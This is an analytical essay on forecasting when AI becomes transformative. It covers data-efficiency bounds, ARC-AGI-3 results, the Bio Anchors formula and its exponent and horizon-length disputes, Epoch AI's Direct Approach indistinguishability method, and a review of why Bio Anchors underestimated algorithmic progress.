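Existing models show how much data is sufficient for their methods, not how much is necessary. Yudkowsky made a version of this point in his May 2008 story *That Alien Message*, in which a large team of physicists and cryptographers studies a transmission from space bit by bit. The team can work out laws comparable to Galileo's law of falling bodies from one or two frames of a picture. Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein, who used evidence more efficiently than other physicists, was still far from the limit of how efficiently evidence can be used.

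Yudkowsky goes further in one passage, writing that a superintelligence watching through a webcam would have general relativity as a hypothesis, though perhaps not its leading one, by the third frame of a falling apple. In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, a computational physicist calls the passage wrong or at least misleading.

The calculations support the physicist's view of what the frames can establish. Three positions at equal intervals are just enough to calculate one acceleration, and many laws would fit it. Newton's and Einstein's predictions for an apple differ by around one part in a billion, while a webcam with 1,000 rows of pixels measures height to about one part in 1,000. A learner that favours simple laws could still list relativity among its hypotheses, which is all Yudkowsky claimed, but it would need other evidence to choose relativity.

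Solomonoff's bound limits an ideal predictor's total error according to the length of the shortest program that generates the data, so where the world has simple rules, a learner could in principle need less data than current models do. No computer can run that predictor. The human brain is better evidence because it is a physical learner that works within feasible time and energy. It shows that large improvements in data efficiency are possible, but not how long engineers will take to find them.

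### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 tests how well a system learns in unfamiliar environments. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* reports that when the benchmark launched in March 2026, people could solve all the environments, while frontier models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to an ARC Prize result quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* reports a score of 79% on the standard setup for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

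This is strong evidence that models have become much better at working out unfamiliar rules while they act. It counts against the view that they can only repeat skills they have seen many examples of, and it strengthens the objection about learning within a prompt.

But the scores don't measure training efficiency, because they leave out the data used to train the model. Suppose one model trains on 10 trillion tokens and needs 50 moves to understand a new game, while its successor trains on 100 trillion and needs 10. Developers may also have trained their models on many similar puzzles. To measure training efficiency, researchers would have to count how much data successive models need to reach the same level, or teach finished models a new skill and count the examples they need.

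### Patel's change of view

Patel's June essay left open whether AI systems that learn less efficiently than people could still solve the research problems that stand between them and human-like learning. By November, Patel expected that they would. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) recalls thinking earlier that year that superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and then to become at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, plausibly as early as 2027.

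Patel attributes the change to three months of debates and to AI's progress in fields where a computer can check the answers, especially mathematics. AI research shares some of this advantage, since a computer can measure whether a training method lowers the loss. Patel also points to evidence that AI is already speeding up AI development, including an assessment by METR, an independent evaluator that spent three months inside Anthropic. If automated research makes years of progress in a single year, a better learning method could come soon, even though today's models learn inefficiently.

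In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, recorded later in November, Patel still argues that current models are less productive because they lack certain learning abilities, and rejects the idea that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. This is consistent with the forecast, which depends on AI finding new methods rather than scaling up existing ones.

The comparison with mathematics is the weakest part of the argument. A proof checker returns a result in seconds, but a large training run can take months, and small runs predict large ones imperfectly, as the errors of the Chinchilla formula show. Ege Erdil, who helped produce the 2024 refit, expects slower progress. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel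 Kokotajlo, the other participant, puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040.

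## Turning the bounds into dated forecasts

A date such as 2040 is hard to check unless somebody writes out the calculation behind it. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), known as Bio Anchors, does this, as does *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023), using a method called the Direct Approach. Both estimate how much computation it would take to train *transformative AI*, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Combining these estimates with projections of when developers will have that much computation gives a date.

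### A network the size of a brain

The main formula in Bio Anchors is

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α.

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a multiplication. The other symbols have these meanings:

- F is the computation the model uses for each *subjective second*, which is a second of thinking at human speed.
- H is the *horizon length*, the number of subjective seconds the model needs before it gets one useful piece of feedback.
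- P is the number of weights, and K × P^α is the number of pieces of feedback needed to train them.

Cotra estimated that the brain performs roughly 10^15 FLOP per second and assumed that the network designs of 2020 would need ten times as much, so F is 10^16. Typical networks perform between 1 and 100 FLOP per weight each time they run, and running a few times per second would match human speech and reaction times. From these figures she estimated P at about 3 × 10^14, slightly below the number of synapses in a brain.

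Learning theory offers an estimate of the exponent α. The number of examples in a PAC guarantee is proportional to the VC dimension, which is roughly proportional to the number of weights, so doubling the weights doubles the data and α is 1. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, an essay about this kind of forecast, adds that for some simple networks and training methods, the size and data terms of the scaling law both have an exponent of one half, which also makes the best data size proportional to model size. Experiments on language models had suggested slower growth, and Cotra settled on a central value of 0.8. Theory didn't provide K, so she took a value of about 1,700 from experiments.

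With these values, P^0.8 is about 3.8 × 10^11, so the model needs about 6.5 × 10^14 pieces of feedback. Multiplying by F gives 6.5 × 10^30 FLOP for each second of horizon length. If feedback takes 32 seconds, training needs about 2 × 10^32 FLOP. If it takes a year, or 32 million seconds, training needs about 2 × 10^38 FLOP. Cotra combined probability distributions instead of central values, and her published medians for these two cases are lower, at about 10^31 and 10^38 FLOP.

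### Seconds or years of feedback

The horizon length was Cotra's largest source of uncertainty. She expected short horizons to be enough for much paid work, such as answering customer calls, because a model can learn most of what it needs by predicting the next few words. But she thought a transformative system would probably have to learn new skills as efficiently as a person. GPT-3 had trained on the equivalent of 3,000 years of reading and was still much less useful than a person in nearly every language-based job. Evolution had selected animals for efficient learning over generations that lasted months or years, so feedback on this ability might take that long too.

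Most tasks mix short and long horizons, and the average depends heavily on the mixture. Suppose a simulated animal must learn to walk, with feedback at every step, and must also learn that walking left for 10,000 steps earns a reward. If walking takes a million weights and the choice of direction takes ten, the average horizon is about 1.1 steps. Cotra also tried a rule in which a fraction q of the training goes to one-second skills, the same fraction of the rest to ten-second skills, and so on up to 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes when q is 0.8 and 4.4 years when q is 0.2.

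She therefore used three horizon lengths, along with three other comparisons from biology. The table gives the weight she put on each. The last column is a simplified calculation of how long developers would need to reach the compute each one implies, starting from 10^23 FLOP, roughly the largest training runs of the time. It assumes that *effective compute*, which counts better algorithms as extra computation, grows 3.6-fold every year. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review by the writer Scott Alexander, reports that Bio Anchors expected this growth rate.

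| Anchor | Basis | Median FLOP | Weight | Years from 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifetime | One brain's computation up to age 32, with a large allowance for worse learning methods | 10^28 | 5% | 9 |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after about 32 seconds | 10^31 | 20% | 14 |
| Genome | As many weights as the human genome has bytes, feedback after years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | 19 |
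| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after about nine hours | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 21 |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after about a year | 10^38 | 15% | 27 |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% | 32 |

The remaining 10% covered the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low. The median of the weights falls on the medium horizon, which gives a date of about 2041. The published forecast was later, mainly because Cotra assumed growth would slow as spending, chips and algorithms approached their limits. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, it gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

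### The dispute over the exponent

In 2022 the Chinchilla experiments, described in the previous section, indicated that data should grow in direct proportion to model size, so α should be 1. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at OpenAI, worked out the consequence in a comment on a post by nostalgebraist (2022), *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. If a transformative model has 100,000 times as many weights as current ones, raising α from 0.8 to 1 multiplies the required computation by 100,000^0.2, or 10. Hilton estimated that this would push the forecast date back by a few years. If computation grows 3.6-fold a year, the delay is 1.8 years.

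The same experiments showed developers how to get better models from the same computation, which ought to bring transformative AI closer. But nostalgebraist pointed out that the results push the Bio Anchors forecast later, because it fixes the model's size by comparison with the brain. It estimates when developers can afford a sufficiently expensive model, however good cheaper models become. Hilton replied that the real gain in efficiency was worth much less than several years of progress. Still, a forecast has a weakness if news of a better training method can push its date back.

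Other measurements of the exponent, collected in *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, differ far more, ranging from roughly 0.3 to 1.6. For a model 100,000 times larger, the high end of that range requires about 3 million times more data than the low end, a difference of 12 years at 3.6-fold annual growth. The essay says many of the measurements are probably wrong, since even leading laboratories have made mistakes in such experiments, and puts more than 50% on an exponent of 1. The theory doesn't prove that α is 1, but it gives a reason to trust the measurements near 1 more than the outliers.

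### Testing the horizon length

Cotra's formula also assumes that training compute is proportional to the horizon length. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) tested this in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* with an agent that labels pictures of handwritten digits and is immediately rewarded for each correct label. They made the rewards harder to learn from by lengthening the horizon. At a horizon of one step, training credited each reward only to the label that earned it. At longer horizons, up to 256 steps, it also credited earlier labels that had nothing to do with the reward.

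The misplaced credit adds noise, which takes more examples to average out. The researchers derived that part of this noise comes from the task itself and the rest grows roughly in proportion to the horizon h, so the number of examples needed should be a constant plus a multiple of h. They measured how many examples agents needed to reach 99% accuracy, and the results followed this pattern closely, though less well for short horizons and large models.

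The constant can matter a lot. Suppose a task takes 1 million examples plus 10,000 for each step of the horizon. Going from a horizon of 1 to 10,000 raises the total from about 1 million to 101 million, a factor of 100. Cotra's formula would raise the total by a factor of 10,000. At much longer horizons the constant hardly matters, and the total grows almost in proportion to the horizon, as it does in Cotra's formula.

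Hilton and colleagues also trained agents on several video games. The results imply values of α from about 0.3 to 1.5, but the researchers consider their measurements too rough to rule out a value of 1 everywhere. The amount of training needed for a given model size varied much more clearly between tasks. A model playing Dota 2, a complex strategy game, needed about 2,000 times as much training as one of the same size labeling digits with a horizon of one step. This supports the idea that some tasks have a large multiplier. But the researchers could vary the horizon precisely only in the digit task, where each picture is independent of the last and the agent never has to explore.

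Long horizons do cause trouble in harder tasks. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) found in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* that standard methods for learning from recorded behaviour failed on complex, long tasks even with a billion recorded steps. Methods that shortened the effective horizon, partly by splitting the agent's decisions into levels, did better.

That remedy also makes H hard to estimate for a real job. Balancing a pole gives feedback in less than a second, while running a company can take years to show results, a difference of up to eight orders of magnitude. But people learning to run a company probably get much of their useful feedback sooner, for example when a customer turns down an offer. Language models also train mostly on predicting the next token and only a little on longer tasks. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* concludes that nobody can yet measure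 H well enough to improve on Cotra's broad guesses, and that short horizons may deserve more weight. That seems right, so the theory of horizon length cannot help much in forecasting a date.

### How long a judge needs

Barnett and Besiroglu ask how much training a language model needs before an expert can no longer tell its writing from a person's, even over a long text. Their approach uses neither the horizon length nor the comparison with brains. They start from the excess loss, which is the model's loss minus the scaling law's irreducible loss.

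The excess loss measures how much better human text is predicted by the true probabilities, with which people write each token, than by the model's. If people write "however" at some point with probability 2% and the model gives it 1%, seeing the word doubles the odds that a person rather than the model wrote the text. This adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the log odds. Tokens that are more likely under the model than in human writing lower the log odds. On human text, the average change per token is exactly the excess loss.

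Suppose the excess loss is 0.01 nats per token (a nat is the unit of loss when using natural logarithms) and an ideal judge stops at 90% confidence.

1. The judge starts with even odds between person and model, so the logarithm of the odds is 0.
2. Each token of human text moves this logarithm by 0.01 on average towards "person".
3. At 90% confidence the odds are 9 to 1, so the judge stops when the logarithm reaches ln 9 = 2.197 in either direction.
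4. The judge stops on the correct side nine times out of ten. The average final value is 0.9 × 2.197 − 0.1 × 2.197 = 1.758.
5. A result by the statistician Abraham Wald connects the two averages: the expected number of tokens is 1.758/0.01, or about 176.

A human judge misses much of the evidence, which Barnett and Besiroglu model with a *slowdown factor*. A judge who is ten times slower needs about 1,760 tokens to be 90% sure who wrote a scientific paper, and would usually finish a shorter paper without being that sure.

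Developers have to cut the excess loss to a tenth to make the necessary text ten times longer. This takes about 3 million times as much computation by the Chinchilla formula with its printed constants, and about 400,000 times as much by the 2024 refit described in the previous section. Reaching an excess loss of 0.01 takes about 6 × 10^32 FLOP by the printed formula and 3 × 10^30 by the refit, so correcting the curve-fitting error lowers the requirement about 190-fold. A summary posted under *Now THIS is forecasting*, a guide to the method, also reports that the correction brings the forecast date closer.

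### A soft upper bound

Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a model indistinguishable from an expert must be as competent as the expert. The reverse doesn't hold, since a program can play Go extremely well without playing like a person. Developers may therefore find a way to reach the same competence with less computation than perfect imitation requires, for example by training with a verifier. The method thus gives an amount of computation that should be enough but may not be necessary.

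Several of its assumptions could fail, so it isn't a mathematical upper bound. It assumes that the scaling law holds far beyond the models it was fitted to and that developers have enough suitable text. Even with the refit, reaching an excess of 0.01 takes about 2.5 × 10^15 tokens, 25 times the 100 trillion at the top of Patel's range for current training. The scaling law also measures the excess only on human text. When the judge reads the model's own writing, the evidence per token can be larger, because the model may occasionally write something no person would.

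The slowdown factor makes the requirement easier to meet because flaws that a judge doesn't notice don't count, but those flaws can still ruin the work. If a model writes a convincing proof with one false step, a slow judge may take it for an expert's, even though the proof is invalid. Being indistinguishable from an expert therefore implies competence only if the judge catches the mistakes that matter for the job.

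Epoch AI, the research group behind the method, used it to forecast dates by adding projections of spending, chips and algorithms. Its staff guessed the slowdown factor, with a 15th percentile of 10 and an 85th percentile of 290. For a text of fixed length, going from 10 to 290 changes the required computation by a factor of more than 100 million, even with the refit. They also guessed how long a text had to be to count as transformative, with an 80% range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens.

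Because the method gives an upper bound, Epoch AI then moved the whole distribution towards 10^25 FLOP, so that a requirement of 10^32 became 10^30. This gave a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030, with a median of 2029 and a 90th percentile of 2084. Epoch AI presented these dates as the output of a simple extrapolation, not as its authors' overall view. The 176-token figure is soundly derived, but the dates depend much more on the guesses that come after it.

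### Which part of Bio Anchors was wrong

The median date of the Direct Approach is still in the future, so nobody can score it yet. Bio Anchors is older, so its inputs have a longer record. In a 2025 report card that Astral Codex Ten draws on, John Crox compared the Bio Anchors forecasts with measured trends. Effective compute was expected to grow 3.6-fold a year but grew about 10.7-fold. The measured figure combines annual growth of 3.6-fold in physical computation and 3.0-fold in algorithmic efficiency.

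Cotra was fairly close on spending and the price of computation, although she left out the trend towards longer training runs. Her largest error was in algorithmic progress, which she put at about 30% a year when it was about 200%. Dividing the 3.6-fold forecast by 1.3 to remove algorithmic progress leaves about 2.8-fold growth in physical computation, which was also too low. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for roughly three quarters of the gap between forecast and actual growth.

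She based the estimate mainly on image recognition, where the computation needed to match a 2012 network halved about every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. She then lowered the estimate, reasoning that researchers find it easier to improve on a narrow benchmark than on a broad ability. Later research found that progress can look ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, because researchers have already made most of the available improvements on the easy ones.

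Changing only the growth rate brings the dates much closer:

| Horizon | Years from 2020 at 3.6-fold growth | Years from 2020 at 10.7-fold growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short | 14 | 8 |
| Medium | 21 | 11 |
| Long | 27 | 15 |

Crox did a fuller calculation with Tom Davidson's 2023 version of Bio Anchors, which also accounts for AI speeding up AI research. With the measured trends, the model's forecast moved from 2043 to 2030.

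The learning-theoretic part therefore didn't cause most of the known error, but it remains untested because nobody has established how much computation transformative AI needs. The two parts are also less separate than the formula suggests. A better algorithm reduces the data or computation a model of a given size needs, which amounts to lowering K or α. A theorem that data must grow in proportion to model size can stay true while researchers keep lowering the constant. Cotra had no estimate from learning theory of how fast they would lower it.

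Keeping only the most plausible anchor barely changes the average forecast, so Astral Codex Ten argues that the choice of anchor hardly matters. But the dates forecast for the short and long horizons are still 13 years apart at the expected growth rate. Faster growth reduces the difference to seven years, so disputes about the requirement now affect the date less than they did in 2020.

The review also rules out the shortest horizon, because measurements by the evaluator METR show that models can already do tasks that take people hours, and transformative AI hasn't arrived. This confuses the length of the tasks a trained model can complete, which METR measures, with H, the time it takes a model to get feedback during training. If models that learned mostly from next-token prediction can do hours of work, this is evidence that short-horizon training achieves more than Cotra assumed.

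Several critics came close to identifying the problem. Nostalgebraist objected that a complicated model could depend on one or two rough guesses, and mentioned algorithmic progress as a secondary example. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, wrote in 2022 that this progress would probably be faster than the forecast assumed, and that using single values for such inputs made the forecast overconfident. Eliezer Yudkowsky distrusted the anchors altogether and expected a new approach to make them irrelevant. According to the review, no such change has happened, but Yudkowsky was right to expect an earlier date.

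### The spread that remains

The error in Bio Anchors is a good reason to distrust forecasts that assume a slowdown without explaining it. It doesn't establish when AI will be able to do all human work, because effective compute can grow quickly while AI still lacks a necessary ability. Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work, and reported on November 17, 2026 that none met its standard for an employee.

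Erdil's median of 2040 for full automation and Patel's expectation of expert-level AI in every field by 2030 are both still defensible. In the simplified calculation, though, 10.7-fold growth reaches even the evolution anchor's 10^41 FLOP by 2038. Someone who accepts Cotra's range of requirements and still expects full automation around 2040 must therefore argue either that growth will slow or that computation isn't the main obstacle. Slow experiments and missing data are plausible obstacles, and a forecast can't account for them just by raising the FLOP requirement.

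### Putting a theorem into a forecast

The following steps help decide how much a theorem should affect a date.

1. **Write the forecast as a calculation.** State the task, the resource it needs, how much of it developers have now and how fast that amount is growing.
2. **Leave the theorem out if it doesn't apply to the task or gives no usable quantity.** The no-free-lunch theorem averages over targets that people don't care about, and the universal approximation theorem doesn't limit the size of the network. Neither should move a date.
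3. **Use it as a constraint if it does apply and its numbers are known.** If AES is secure, a forecast that AI will learn to decrypt it from examples should have a probability near zero in every year. An amount that is probably sufficient can limit a forecast from the other side. Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, defends Cotra's method as a way to set such limits.
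4. **Use it as a prior on an exponent if it describes only how a requirement grows.** For data and model size, a reasonable starting point is an exponent of 1 with a wide range around it. Measurements should then narrow the range, and the constant has to come from experiments.
5. **Convert each uncertainty into years.** If a requirement could be wrong by some factor, divide the logarithm of that factor by the logarithm of annual growth. A tenfold error is worth 1.8 years at 3.6-fold growth and about one year at 10.7-fold growth.

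The last step also shows where more research would help most. In Hilton's example, changing the exponent in Bio Anchors from 0.8 to 1 moves the date by about two years. Correcting the estimate of algorithmic progress alone moves the medium-horizon date by about eight years, and Cotra had spent less time on that estimate than on any of the model's other three main components.
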